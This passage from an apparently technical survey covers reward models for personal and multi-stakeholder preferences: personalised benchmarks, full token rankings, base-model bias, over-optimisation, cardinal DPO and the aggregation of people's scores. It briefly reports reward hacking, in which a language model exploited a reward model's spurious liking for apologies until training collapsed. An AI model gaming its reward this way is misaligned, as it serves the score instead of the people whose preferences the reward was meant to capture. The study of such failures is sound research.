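Researchers also select data in ways that affect the accuracy they report. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025) built a test from the choices of 131 Chatbot Arena users and 723 PRISM participants. It kept only people with at least five comparisons, prompts for which personal taste seemed relevant, and pairs on which five language-model judges disagreed strongly. A reward model will be less accurate on such pairs than on ordinary ones. *One Adapts to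 Any* (2026) kept half of its users out of the main training, then adapted to them from a few examples. This tests whether a method works for new people, not only for new choices by people in the training data.

### How well the models predict individuals

Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized RewardBench*, compared several methods on questions about art, lifestyle and society. Each question came with a list of what its author wanted from an answer. Google's Gemini 3 Flash wrote one answer that met these wishes and one that avoided them, and a reward model had to give the first a higher score. The share of pairs it got right was:

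| Reward model | Art | Lifestyle | Society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, pooled | 59.3% | 57.5% | 60.9% |
| VPL | 58.3% | 67.3% | 67.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash as judge | 72.4% | 75.9% | 75.5% |

VPL improved on the pooled model in two of the three areas. Of three other personalised methods, one did about as well as VPL, one performed close to the pooled model, and one did no better than guessing. The dataset has only one question per user, so the researchers had to adapt methods designed to learn from several questions per user.

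The best result provides little evidence about personalisation, because Gemini, which had also written the answers, received no information about the user. Ma and colleagues attribute such results to overlap between what individuals want and what people want in general. Their human evaluators did rate the rejected answers as slightly less helpful, at about 4.3 to 4.6 out of 5, against 4.9 to 5.0 for the chosen ones. The users also didn't choose between the answers themselves, so the benchmark measures agreement with a written list of wishes, which may differ from what they would choose.

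Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, went back to the people. They used PRISM to tune one language model on everybody's choices and another that also had a learned description of each participant, made from shared components with personal weights. Two years after the original study, 530 participants returned and compared these models with an untuned one and one that received personal information in its prompt. They saw an opening answer from each, without knowing which model had written it, and picked the one they liked best:

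| Language model | Share of first choices |
|---|---|
| Tuned on personal choices | 31.8% |
| Tuned on pooled choices | 28.5% |
| Personal information in the prompt | 17.7% |
| Untuned | 22.0% |

Most of the improvement came from learning from other people's choices, and the personal weights added a further benefit of borderline statistical significance. Kirk and colleagues suggest that people's preferences have much in common. They also note that a pooled model can adapt to people indirectly, because different people ask about different things. Their experiment tested tuned language models, not reward scores, so it is only indirect evidence of how accurate an individual's reward model would be.

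The same study shows how consistent people are. Participants rated whole conversations out of 100 and also ranked them. They gave their highest rating to their top-ranked conversation in 68.8 per cent of cases. Across all pairs of conversations, excluding ties, the ratings and rankings gave the same order about 79 per cent of the time. GPT-4o, which received each participant's profile and the four transcripts, matched their rankings on about 61 per cent of pairs. A reward model that matched the rankings on 79 per cent of pairs would therefore be about as accurate as the participants' own ratings, although people may be more consistent about short answers.

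### When to call the ordering hers

A reward model with 60 per cent accuracy on pairs would put about four of the ten pairs formed by five answers in the wrong order, compared with about five for random guessing. A developer can use such a model to improve the average user's experience, but has little basis for telling one stakeholder that she prefers the answer ranked third to the one ranked fourth.

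The published figures are also averages over many people. If a developer keeps ten of a participant's 20 comparisons for testing and the model gets six right, its true accuracy for her could easily be below 50 per cent or above 75. To show that the ordering reflects her preferences, the developer would need to collect many more of her choices, including repeated ones, and check that the personal model predicts them better than the pooled one. Otherwise the ordering mostly describes the people the method matches her with, and the method's shared functions may be unable to represent her preferences.

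Bachmann and colleagues' framework needs this evidence for every stakeholder. Without it, an apparent violation of the framework's axioms may reflect only an error in one person's reward model.

### When the stakeholder is a group

A group can supply many more comparisons than one person, so developers might treat it as a single stakeholder to avoid these demands. In the university-advice example, the parents' association is one stakeholder with one ordering, but a reward model fitted to its members' choices is still a pooled model, so everything said above about Borda scores applies within the association.

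Pooling preferences within groups can even reverse the majority preference of their members. Suppose that in each of three associations, 60 per cent of members rank the answers A ≻ B ≻ C and 40 per cent rank them B ≻ C ≻ A. A standard reward model ranks the answers B ≻ A ≻ C for all three associations. The associations, treated as stakeholders, then unanimously prefer B to A, even though 60 per cent of each association's members prefer A to B. Under Bachmann and colleagues' unanimity axiom, the system may not return A when B is available. With majority labels, each association's ordering would be A ≻ B ≻ C, and the system could not return B when A is available.

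People grouped only by a demographic category may have little in common. In Kirk and colleagues' experiment, a language model given only a participant's demographic details received an average rating of 52 out of 100. The rating was 59 when the model was also given a summary of the participant's earlier preferences, and 65 for the model with learned personal weights. Some of the difference arose because the models with information in the prompt wrote shorter answers, so the comparison doesn't isolate how informative demographics are.

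An organised group often has its own way of deciding. The parents' association, for example, may have a board or hold votes under rules its members have accepted. The association's ordering of outcomes is then the one those rules produce, and the developer can train the reward model on comparisons that the board or the members have approved under those rules. If a group has no such rules, somebody has to choose a method, such as Borda scores or majority votes, before the group has an ordering that a reward model could learn.

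## Ten reward models rank every one-word answer

Developers usually test a reward model on a few answers at a time, which shows only part of how it ranks answers. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) computed complete rankings of one-token answers. They had ten reward models score every token in their vocabularies as an answer to the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" A token is a unit of text that a language model reads or writes in one step, such as a short word or a piece of a longer one.

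Nine of the models came from the top twenty on the RewardBench leaderboard in January 2025. The tenth was the best model with two billion parameters. Four of the ten were based on Google's Gemma 2, which has a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens, and six on Meta's Llama 3 family, which has about 128,000. The tokens include words in many languages, word fragments, pieces of computer code, emoji and blank spaces. Ranking every two-token answer would require more than 16 billion scores even with the smaller vocabulary.

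### Love or freedom

One developer trained two of the models on the same preference data, one based on Gemma and the other on Llama. The Gemma model ranked "LOVE" first, with "wonder" and "hope" near the top. The Llama model ranked "freedom" first, with "opportunity" and "discovery" close behind. The Gemma model's lowest-ranked answers were mostly slurs and words for violence, several of them tied at −9.5, presumably because of rounding. The Llama model's lowest-ranked answers were mostly fragments of code.

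A person could reasonably rank either love or freedom first. But if two models trained on the same labels rank them differently, the labels don't determine which comes first.

The ten models' scores are on very different scales, with averages from −30.4 to 16.6, so only their rankings can be compared. Christian and colleagues compared them using Kendall's τ, the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. It is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. All the models' token rankings were positively correlated, some much more strongly than others.

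The researchers also had the models rank 7,530 things, people and concepts from EloEverything, a website where visitors vote on which of two items they rank higher. They changed the prompt to allow answers of several words, such as "Freedom of the press". The average τ between two models was 0.55, so leaving ties aside, they ordered about 78 per cent of pairs the same way. Five models ranked "Unconditional love" first, while one ranked "Sports bra" first and another the book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. All ten models scored well on the same benchmark, but a developer who replaced one with another would reverse more than a fifth of the pairs on average.

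### What the base model contributes

The ten models may disagree partly because they had different training sets, which could reflect annotators with different preferences. Most tokens are also unlike anything in the training data, which consist mainly of whole answers. Annotators don't normally judge whether a scrap of code is a better answer than a blank space, so how a model ranks the two may depend on the network's starting point or on chance. The lack of such comparisons explains less of the disagreement about the EloEverything items, which are all meaningful.

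Christian and colleagues tested which factors predicted how similar two models' rankings were. Base model, developer, size and leaderboard position each did on their own. In a combined regression, leaderboard position explained most of the similarity and base model explained a little more. However, the three highest-placed models were all large Gemma models and the next six all used Llama, so the effects of these factors are hard to separate with only ten models.

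In a follow-up study, *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of the base model, the language model that developers train into a reward model. They used 263 words that experts had classified as expressing either agency, such as "success" and "freedom", or communion, such as "love" and "family". Across 27 prompts that asked for something good, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and the Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. On average, the ten top-scoring tokens included 5 communion words and no agency words for Gemma, and 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words for Llama.

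The base models already differed in this way before becoming reward models. Reinforcement learning ideally multiplies an answer's probability by exp(βr), so the researchers could treat the logarithm of the ratio between an answer's probabilities in two language models as a reward score, up to an added constant and a choice of unit. They weighted this logarithm by the average of the two probabilities, because answers that neither model would give can have extreme ratios. For example, an answer with a probability of 40 per cent in Gemma and 10 per cent in Llama scores 0.25 × log(0.10/0.40), or −0.35. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 comparisons between a Llama model and a Gemma model.

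The researchers then trained new reward models on the two base models, using the same data and settings. With 77,000 comparisons, the difference in how they ranked the two kinds of words shrank during the first third of training and then stayed roughly constant. Offsetting the difference took at least about 100,000 comparisons. Even with that many, reward models based on Alibaba's Qwen differed from the other two.

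One stakeholder will provide far fewer than 100,000 comparisons, so much of the ranking from a reward model built for one person may come from the base model. A developer could check this by training two reward models on her choices, each from a different base model. Where the two disagree, her choices have not determined the order. Agreement is weaker evidence that they have, because the base models may share a bias from similar training text.

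### Asking for the worst thing

Christian and colleagues also had the original ten models score answers to prompts asking for the best and the worst thing ever. The scores for "best" closely matched those for "greatest", but the scores for "worst" were not simply the reverse of those for "best". Many tokens scored low for both "best" and "worst", others scored high for only one, and a few, including "depends" and "impossible", scored high for both.

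A reward model ranks answers to a question, so this pattern isn't incoherent. Code is a bad answer to both questions, and "depends" is a passable one. So if something ranks low as an answer to "What is the greatest thing ever?", a developer can't conclude that a stakeholder dislikes it.

The wording also changed where scores were most sensitive to a word's emotional value. Scores rose more steeply with emotional value among positive words than among negative ones in eight of the ten models for "greatest" and in nine for "best". For "worst", the slope was steeper among negative words on average, but only five models showed this. People can react similarly. In a classic experiment, people choosing between two holidays tended to pick one with striking attractions and drawbacks over a bland one, but people cancelling one of two bookings tended to cancel that same holiday.

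Christian and colleagues worry that asking annotators only for the better answer produces reward models that distinguish poorly between bad answers. A stakeholder's ranking may also depend on whether she is asked which answer is better or which is worse. A developer could test this by asking her for the better answer in some pairs and the worse answer in others, then checking whether both sets of choices fit one ranking.

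Scores are hard to compare across prompts because each prompt's scores include their own unknown constant. In a search for high-scoring three-token answers, the small Gemma-based model gave at most 9.4 when the prompt asked for the greatest thing and 4.6 when it asked for the worst. The constants could explain that gap, so it doesn't show that the model penalises negative answers.

### Common words and names of groups

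The models tended to give higher scores to words that are more common in English. Some of this could arise because positive words are more common, so Christian and colleagues repeated the analysis with an adjustment for emotional value. The number of models with a statistically significant preference for common words was:

| Prompt | Frequency alone | Adjusted for emotional value |
|---|---|---|
| Best thing | 10 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
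| Greatest thing | 8 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Worst thing | 7 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

Emotional value therefore explains most of the effect for "best" but none of it for "worst". Christian and colleagues suspect the base model is responsible because it learned to predict common words. A stakeholder might also prefer familiar words because they are clearer, but the developer would need the stakeholder's own choices to establish that.

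Names of identity groups scored very low. The three-billion-parameter Llama-based model ranked "homosexuals" second from last among all its tokens, which include fragments of code. A search for low-scoring answers of two or three tokens found "Jews" in the results for both the greatest thing and the worst thing. Any mention of the group therefore seems to lower the score, whether the context is positive or negative.

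Christian and colleagues suggest that this is a side effect of training for harmlessness. If the names appear mostly in abusive answers that annotators rejected, a reward model can learn to give the names themselves low scores. The researchers didn't examine the training data, so this explanation is unconfirmed. If it is right, the annotators may have objected only to the abuse, and the ordering would misrepresent both them and the people it demeans.

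### Comparison with human votes

The EloEverything data contain 1.8 million votes by 12,515 people. The site combines the votes into one ranking using Elo, a rating system developed for chess. The average τ between this human ranking and the models' rankings was 0.29, ranging from 0.22 to 0.39. Ignoring ties, a typical model therefore agreed with the human ranking on about 65 per cent of pairs, whereas two models agreed with each other on 78 per cent.

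Some of the largest differences involved science, sex and identity:

| Item | Human rank | Average model rank |
|---|---|---|
| Universe | 1 | 320 |
| Gravity | 7 | 320 |
| Electronics | 78 | 3,966 |
| Human sexual activity | 45 | 5,913 |
| Black people | 203 | 6,591 |

The models generally favoured feelings and ideals such as "Hope" and "Happiness". People ranked "The Holocaust" last, but most of the models ranked it substantially higher. Agreement with the human ranking was weak at both ends, with a τ of 0.19 among the top 100 items and 0.08 among the bottom 100. Some drop is normal within such narrow groups because neighbouring items are close in value and their order is uncertain.

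The human ranking is a poor guide to any particular person's preferences. It pools votes from volunteers who may not be representative, and the public data don't show who cast which vote. The site also shows pictures and asks which item people "rank higher", which can mean more important as well as better. Someone may rank gravity above hope as more important and still prefer a chatbot that answers "hope". The models' rankings agree too little with those of EloEverything's voters to substitute for them, but the low agreement doesn't measure how well the models' rankings represent the annotators who trained them.

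### Accuracy at the top

Much of the disagreement between token rankings may never affect a user, because developers show people the highest-scoring answers and no sensible system would return a fragment of code. The greater danger is that a ranking can be almost entirely correct and still have a bad answer at the top.

Suppose a reward model ranks 1,000 answers correctly except that it puts the worst one first. Of the 1,000 × 999 / 2 = 499,500 pairs of answers, it misorders only the 999 that include the worst answer. Its accuracy on pairs is therefore 99.8 per cent, but a developer who selects its top answer gets the worst one.

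The risk of returning the worst answer grows with the number of answers the developer considers. If she draws N of the 1,000 at random and returns the highest-scoring one, the risk is N/1,000, or 0.2 per cent for two answers, 1.6 per cent for 16, and 100 per cent for all of them. A test on random pairs measures only the risk for two answers.

Low accuracy can also be harmless. Suppose another model ranks the best 100 answers correctly above the rest but puts the other 900 in random order. It gets about half of the 404,550 pairs among those 900 wrong, so its overall accuracy is only about 60 per cent, but it still picks the best answer from the full set.

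Real reward models can rank bad answers near the top. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) describes a wrong answer to a mathematical problem that scored higher than 99.8 per cent of the answers in the experiment. It was long and set out its reasoning step by step, but it ignored the required format. In the longer searches by Christian and colleagues, one of the highest-scoring answers about the best thing ever included the words "Keep it imperfections beautiful Cheers friend!"

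### How selection separates scores from quality

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happens as developers select more strongly for high reward-model scores. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used a large "gold" reward model to label 100,000 comparisons in place of people. They trained smaller reward models on these labels, used them to choose answers, and checked the chosen answers against the gold model's scores.

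The gold score at first rose as selection became stronger, then fell, while the smaller model's own score kept rising. Researchers call this over-optimisation. Gao and colleagues measured the strength of selection by how far it moves the distribution of answers from the language model's original one. For best-of-N sampling, this distance, called the KL divergence, is log N − (N − 1)/N. Writing d for its square root, they found that the gain in gold score followed the formula

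gain = d × (α − βd),

where α and β depend on the reward model and its data (this β is unrelated to the one in exp(βr)). The gain peaks when d = α/(2β). If α is 1 and β is 0.25, for example, it is 0.90 for N = 16, reaches its maximum of 1.00 at about N = 147, and drops to 0.66 for N = 60,000. The researchers had chosen the formula using values of N up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted their results up to 60,000.

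Ordinary random error can't explain the fall. Suppose a score is the true value plus independent noise, and both follow normal distributions with equal variance. An answer that scores 2 above the mean is then, on average, truly 1 above it. Selecting for higher scores still raises the true value, but by half as much as it raises the score. For the true value to fall, the errors must have some other pattern, such as being especially large among the highest-scoring answers.

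*Chasing the Tail* (2025) proves that when selection is strong, a reward model's errors in scoring the best answers matter far more than its other errors. In its simulations, a reward model with such errors looked adequate under weak selection, but the quality of the chosen answers collapsed as selection grew stronger. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) explains this by splitting a score into a true part and a spurious part, both of which selection increases. It includes a simple case in which RLHF makes acceptable answers rarer even though the reward predicted acceptability in the training data.

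Reinforcement learning can systematically exploit such a spurious part. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) reports a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to apologies. The language model learned to exploit this and kept apologising until training collapsed. Annotators may well have preferred apologetic answers in some of the original comparisons, but that wouldn't mean they wanted an apology every time.

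### How much selection the data support

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, examine how the number of comparisons limits the benefit of selection. In their theory, each possible answer has an independent true value drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A share p of all answers suits any given prompt. With M comparisons and a distance of at most K from the original language model, the average gain is at most

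σ × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

The second term in the minimum comes from the limited number of answers the data can cover. M comparisons can involve at most 2M different answers, of which about 2pM suit the prompt. The data contain no information about answers outside the comparisons, so selection can't be expected to do better than the best of those 2pM. If pM is 1,000, the limit is 3.9σ. A hundred times as many comparisons raise it only to 4.9σ.

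K should grow in line with log(pM). For best-of-N sampling, this means N should grow roughly in proportion to the number of comparisons, so a developer with little data from a stakeholder should search through fewer answers than one with a lot.

Aouad and colleagues tested the theory on up to 300,000 comparisons, using a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of human annotators. They scored 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts and recorded the best average result that any N achieved. For the smallest reward model, a curve proportional to the square root of log M, plus a constant, explained 99.2 per cent of the variation, while a straight line in M explained only 57.1 per cent. A curve in log M explained 99.0 per cent, so returns diminish sharply for that model, but the exact formula remains uncertain. The evidence for the square root was stronger with larger reward models and error-free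 labels. All these results concern agreement with another reward model, and the researchers leave tests with human preferences to future work.

### Can benchmarks predict the result?

RewardBench 2 makes the usual task harder by asking a reward model to find the one right answer among four in most of its categories. Malik and colleagues compared the benchmark scores of 113 reward models with their results in best-of-16 sampling on mathematics, programming and other tasks. The correlation was 0.87, which is good evidence that the benchmark helps developers predict which reward model will select good answers. But an error that affects one answer in 1,000 would rarely matter when choosing from 16, although it could determine which answer is chosen from thousands.

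Benchmark scores were less useful for predicting the results of reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues used 17 reward models to train the same language model, whose average score on a set of tasks was 54.1 before training. Reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similar results, close to the 60.3 of a comparable language model trained by direct preference optimization. Results dropped sharply when the reward model and the language model came from different base models, or when the reward model had learned from different kinds of prompts. In these cases, some of the highest-scoring reward models produced little or no improvement. Malik and colleagues therefore recommend copying a successful reward model's training recipe instead of using the model itself.

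*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) gives another reason accuracy isn't enough. It proves that reinforcement learning is slow when a reward model gives nearly the same score to all the answers the language model currently writes. A reward model that ranked those answers perfectly, but with gaps of only 0.001 between scores, would be ideal for best-of-N sampling but slow for reinforcement learning. A less accurate reward model with larger gaps can improve the language model faster. Since the gaps depend on which answers the language model writes, the best reward model for one language model may not be the best for another.

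Benchmarks for individual preferences have less evidence behind them. Ma and colleagues checked whether three such benchmarks ranked reward models in the same order as the models' results in actual use. For best-of-N sampling, the rank correlation was 0.26 for their own benchmark and 0.09 for each of the other two. For reinforcement learning, it was 0.37 for their own and 0.03 and 0.14 for the others. The comparison covered only six reward models, too few for even a correlation of 0.8 to be statistically significant. These figures therefore can't yet show whether a high score on a personalised benchmark means better answers for the person.

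The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes the relationship between accuracy and later performance as poorly understood. *CriticHack* (2026) reports a similar problem in robotics, where the errors of a reward model that judged images were concentrated in the cases that training made more common.

A developer can test the top of a ranking by generating as many answers as the finished system will consider, scoring them all, and asking the stakeholder to compare the highest-scoring answer with a few ordinary ones. In the example with 1,000 answers, one such comparison would expose the mistake. The stakeholder would have to judge 500 randomly chosen pairs, on average, to find one that the model ranked in the wrong order.

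## Comparing whole language models: the willingness-to-pay experiment

A developer who wants the best answer to one prompt needs only the top of the ranking to be right. Choosing between two language models takes more information, because each model answers many prompts and may answer the same prompt differently each time.

Suppose a prompt has a bad, a fair and a good answer. Model 1 always gives the fair answer, while Model 2 gives the bad answer half the time and the good one half the time. Here are two sets of scores that put the answers in the same order:

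| Bad | Fair | Good | Model 1's average | Model 2's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 0 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1.5 |

Model 2 is better according to the scores in the upper row, but Model 1 is better according to those in the lower row. A stakeholder who only reports which of two answers is better would give the same reports in both cases, so a developer can't tell from those reports which model the stakeholder would rather use.

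Sometimes the order of the answers from worst to best is enough to compare two models. If Model 3 gives the bad answer 20 per cent of the time and the good answer 50 per cent, and Model 4 gives the bad answer 30 per cent of the time and the good answer 40 per cent, Model 3 has the higher average under any scores that keep the order. But two real models will usually each do better on some prompts.

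### When averages represent a preference

Comparing averages makes sense only if the stakeholder's own preferences between gambles follow them. The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern worked out when this is the case. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, explain the four conditions. Her preferences must be complete and transitive, as in a weak ordering, but over gambles as well as outcomes. If A, B and C are outcomes or gambles, the other two conditions are:

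- Independence: A ≽ B exactly when a gamble that gives A with probability p and otherwise C is at least as good as one that gives B with probability p and otherwise C.
- Continuity: if A ≽ B ≽ C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

Bowling and colleagues illustrate independence with food. Someone who prefers an apple to a banana should also prefer a coin flip that gives an apple on heads and chocolate on tails to a flip with the same odds that gives a banana on heads and chocolate on tails.

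A preference meets all four conditions exactly when it ranks every gamble by its average utility, called expected utility, under some utility function. Only the function's zero point and unit are arbitrary, as on a temperature scale. Continuity lets us measure utility by comparing an answer with gambles. For example, we can set the utility of the bad answer to 0 and that of the good one to 3. If the stakeholder finds the fair answer exactly as good as a gamble with a one-in-three chance of the good answer and otherwise the bad one, the fair answer has a utility of 1. If the chance of the good answer has to be two in three for them to be equally good, the fair answer has a utility of 2.

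Some preferences described earlier fail these conditions. A stakeholder who can't compare a warm reply with a blunt one violates completeness. A stakeholder who puts an agent's obedience to a shutdown order above any amount of work violates continuity. She prefers obedience with good work to obedience with poor work, but she would choose obedience with poor work over any gamble between obedience with good work and disobedience, however small the chance of disobedience.

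### From answers to models

Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, apply this theory to language models. A model π gives answer y to prompt x with probability π(y | x). They show that a preference between models meets the four conditions exactly when some function r ranks the models by

value of π = the sum, over all x and y, of π(y | x) × r(x, y).

Each prompt appears once in the sum, so r has to reflect how much the prompt matters as well as how good the answer is. All else equal, r has to differ more between answers to a prompt that users send a thousand times a day than between answers to one they send once a year.

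The formula cannot represent preferences about how answers relate to each other. Suppose an admissions office asks a chatbot about two applicants who differ only in name, and wants the same recommendation for both. The office prefers models that accept both or reject both to models that accept only one. But the values of the two consistent models have the same sum as the values of the two inconsistent ones, because each pair of models includes one acceptance and one rejection of each applicant. So no scores can rank both consistent models above both inconsistent ones.

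Even for preferences that fit the formula, Whitfill and Slocum prove that no algorithm can always find the best available model from labels that record only which of two answers to a prompt is better. In the proof, two models differ on two prompts, with Model 1 better on the first and Model 2 better on the second. One developer cares more about the first prompt, and another cares more about the second. Both developers rank the answers to each prompt the same way, so they supply identical labels. The algorithm therefore has to pick the same model for both, which is the worse model for one of them.

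In Whitfill and Slocum's example, one model corrects a dangerous medical error on one prompt, an improvement worth 100. Another model improves spelling and style on two other prompts, worth 0.2 each. The second model wins on two of the three prompts, but the first model's improvement is worth more in total, 100 compared with 0.4.

Ordinary training already involves trade-offs of this kind. Whitfill and Slocum tracked 100 held-out examples during a run of direct preference optimization (DPO). The overall loss fell, but 27 per cent of the examples had a higher loss than at the start.

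### Which changes of scale are harmless

Two functions r₁ and r₂ rank all possible models alike exactly when

r₁(x, y) = a × r₂(x, y) + b(x),

where a is a positive number that is the same for every prompt, and b(x) can differ from prompt to prompt. Whitfill and Slocum prove this by mixing models. A model that copies π₁ half the time and π₂ the other half must have a value halfway between theirs under both functions, and only a change of this form preserves all such midpoints.

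A small example shows the difference between adding and multiplying:

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Score on a medical question | 4 | 1 |
| Score on a cover letter | 2 | 3 |
| Total | 6 | 4 |
| Total after adding 10 to both letter scores | 16 | 14 |
| Total after multiplying both letter scores by 5 | 14 | 16 |

The constants that pairwise data doesn't determine for each prompt therefore don't affect this comparison, as long as both models answer the same prompts. They would affect the result if a developer tested one model on medical questions and the other on letter-writing.

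Multiplying the scores for one prompt by a positive constant can reverse the ranking of models, although best-of-N sampling would still pick the same answers. Annotators can cause this kind of rescaling if they notice differences in style more easily than medical errors. They will then agree more often about the letters, and a Bradley–Terry fit will spread the letter scores further apart.

### What annotators would pay

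To get differences that are comparable across prompts, Whitfill and Slocum asked annotators to choose the better answer and state the most they would pay to receive it instead of the other one. They assume that each extra dollar is worth the same to the annotator, however many she has already spent, which economists call quasi-linear utility. The stated amount then equals the difference in r. Training looks for scores that minimise the average of

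(r(x, better answer) − r(x, worse answer) − amount)².

This method finds the best available model if the amounts are accurate for every pair. Whitfill and Slocum also built cardinal DPO, a version of DPO that learns from the amounts.

Five annotators, a mix of undergraduates and experienced freelancers, made more than 25,000 judgments on pairs of answers from an Anthropic dataset and Chatbot Arena. They said stating an amount took about 6 to 10 per cent longer than only choosing an answer. One pair received a value of 6.34 because the rejected answer to a question about data structures was just the spreadsheet error "#NAME?". Another received 0.13 because both answers about the nuclear family were accurate and one was only slightly more formal and informative.

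The researchers then compared each trained model's implied score differences with held-out amounts. The mean squared error was 55.92 per cent lower for cardinal DPO than for ordinary DPO. This is good evidence that the amounts contain more than noise. But it doesn't show that they measure what matters to a stakeholder, because cardinal DPO trains on such amounts and minimises this kind of error, while ordinary DPO doesn't use them.

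### Did the amounts lead to better models?

The most direct test used pairs of models that differed on only three prompts, few enough for annotators to judge each model as a whole. Annotators gave their choices and willingness-to-pay amounts for each prompt, then said which model they preferred overall. Cardinal DPO favoured the preferred model in 90.3 per cent of 401 cases, and ordinary DPO did so in 83.3 per cent.

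In the 48 cases where the methods disagreed, cardinal DPO had a success rate of 91.7 per cent and ordinary DPO 33.3 per cent. The rates add up to more than 100 per cent because either pick counted as correct when the annotator was indifferent, which must have happened 12 times. In the other 36 cases, cardinal DPO picked the preferred model 32 times and ordinary DPO 4 times.

Willingness-to-pay amounts therefore help when a model's wins and losses differ in importance, but simple choices were enough in most cases. The same annotators supplied the amounts and the overall verdicts, so the test shows that their answers were consistent with each other. It doesn't show whether they would stand by those answers after using the models. Whitfill and Slocum also tried several designs in a pilot and expanded the one with promising results, which may make the advantage of using amounts look larger than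 it is.

In a simulation, an existing reward model supplied exact score differences for a large set of answers. Cardinal DPO's improvement in average reward was about 50 per cent larger than ordinary DPO's, and it did better after 2,000 training steps than ordinary DPO did after 14,000. That shows what perfect amounts could achieve. With the amounts from the five annotators, the results were more modest:

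| Measure | DPO | Cardinal DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Gives the preferred answer | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Same, weighted by stated amount | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Same, weighted by importance as judged by Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Pairs that differ in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Pairs that differ in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins against GPT-4 on the Arena-Hard benchmark | 3.8% | 5.9% |

Cardinal DPO did worse on style and better on substance, which is expected if annotators put higher amounts on substance. However, Whitfill and Slocum give no margins of error for these figures, and the unweighted results are close to chance. These results also depend heavily on how strongly training keeps the model near its starting point. With a weaker constraint, cardinal DPO gave the preferred answer 65 per cent of the time and ordinary DPO 50 per cent. With a stronger one, both gave it only 34 per cent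 of the time.

### How far to trust the amounts

Annotators didn't have to pay the amounts they stated. Whitfill and Slocum cite a 2005 meta-analysis to support their view that hypothetical and real payments don't differ greatly. If annotators doubled every amount, the ranking of models would stay the same, because the theorem allows all amounts to be multiplied by a common factor. Exaggeration would matter if it varied by topic, for example if people overstated what they would pay for medical accuracy but not for a better cover letter.

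The amount someone would pay for one answer also doesn't reflect how often the prompt comes up. If an answer to a medical question is worth $5 and a cover letter $1, but users ask for ten times as many cover letters, the letters are worth more in total. The developer has to sample prompts in proportion to their use or weight the amounts by frequency.

How often a person chooses one answer over another also gives cardinal information. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) notes that a Bradley–Terry fit would recover one person's utilities, up to an added constant, from enough repeated comparisons. If the bad, fair and good answers had scores of 0, 1 and 3, she would pick the fair answer over the bad one 73 per cent of the time and the good one over the fair one 88 per cent of the time. With scores of 0, 2 and 3, the percentages would be swapped. Whitfill and Slocum's impossibility theorem doesn't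 rule this out, because it assumes that labels always match the labeller's preference.

This works only if a given difference in value produces the same amount of noise on every pair. Whitfill and Slocum object that people will almost always reject both an obvious spelling mistake and dangerous medical advice, although the advice matters far more. Even if the noise assumption held, large differences would be as hard to measure as the priority on shutdown, because annotators would almost never choose the worse answer.

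Their statistical argument against the Bradley–Terry model is weaker. They note that the amounts are more tightly bunched than a logistic distribution. But the Bradley–Terry model describes how judgments of the same pair vary, and makes no prediction about how differences in value vary from pair to pair. Each pair in their training data had only one annotator, so those data can't be used to test the model's assumption about how judgments of the same pair vary.

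### Adding up different people's scores

Whitfill and Slocum interpret r as the developer's own preference, so they aren't trying to combine different people's preferences, but they still have to combine amounts from five annotators. They do this by dividing each annotator's amounts by their standard deviation. They justify the division with the theorem that allows one common factor, but they use five different factors, each for a different set of pairs. The division is reasonable if the annotators have the same preferences and differ only in how much they value a dollar, but it removes a real difference if one annotator cares more about the answers than another.

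The problem is unavoidable when the people are stakeholders with conflicting interests. In the university-advice example, the authorities' scores for answers A, B and C were 1.2, 1.2 and −0.5, the parents' were 2.0, 0.3 and 0.3, and the university's were −1, −1 and 3. Adding them up gives:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores as given | 2.2 | 0.5 | 2.8 |
| Parents' scores multiplied by 10 | 20.2 | 3.2 | 5.5 |

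Multiplying the parents' scores by ten changes the winner from C to A, even though it doesn't change anyone's ordering or preferences between gambles. A sum can get around Arrow's theorem, but choosing the right sum requires knowing how the parents' unit compares with the university's.

Other rules need different information. Halpern and colleagues compare an answer that gives everyone a utility of 2 with one that gives half the people 3 and the other half 1. The sums are equal, but the product of the utilities, known as Nash welfare, is higher for the first answer (with two people, 2 × 2 = 4 versus 3 × 1 = 3). Multiplying one person's utilities by ten multiplies both products by ten, so the order stays the same. But adding 5 to the second person's utilities reverses the order, because the products become 2 × 7 = 14 and 3 × 6 = 18.

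| Rule | Multiply one person's scores | Add a constant to one person's scores |
|---|---|---|
| Highest sum | Can change the winner | Cannot |
| Highest product (scores above zero) | Cannot | Can |
| Highest score for the worst-off person | Can | Can |

Bradley–Terry scores have no fixed zero, so a developer who wants to use products or protect the worst-off person first needs to anchor each person's scores. For sums, the developer needs a common unit, and every candidate involves a judgment about people:

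- Money gives more influence to those who can afford to pay more.
- Giving everyone's scores the same range or standard deviation assumes that everyone has equally much at stake.
- The Bradley–Terry unit depends on how consistently people choose. If two parents care equally about scholarships, but one picks the better answer 75 per cent of the time and the other 90 per cent, the second parent's score difference is twice as large.

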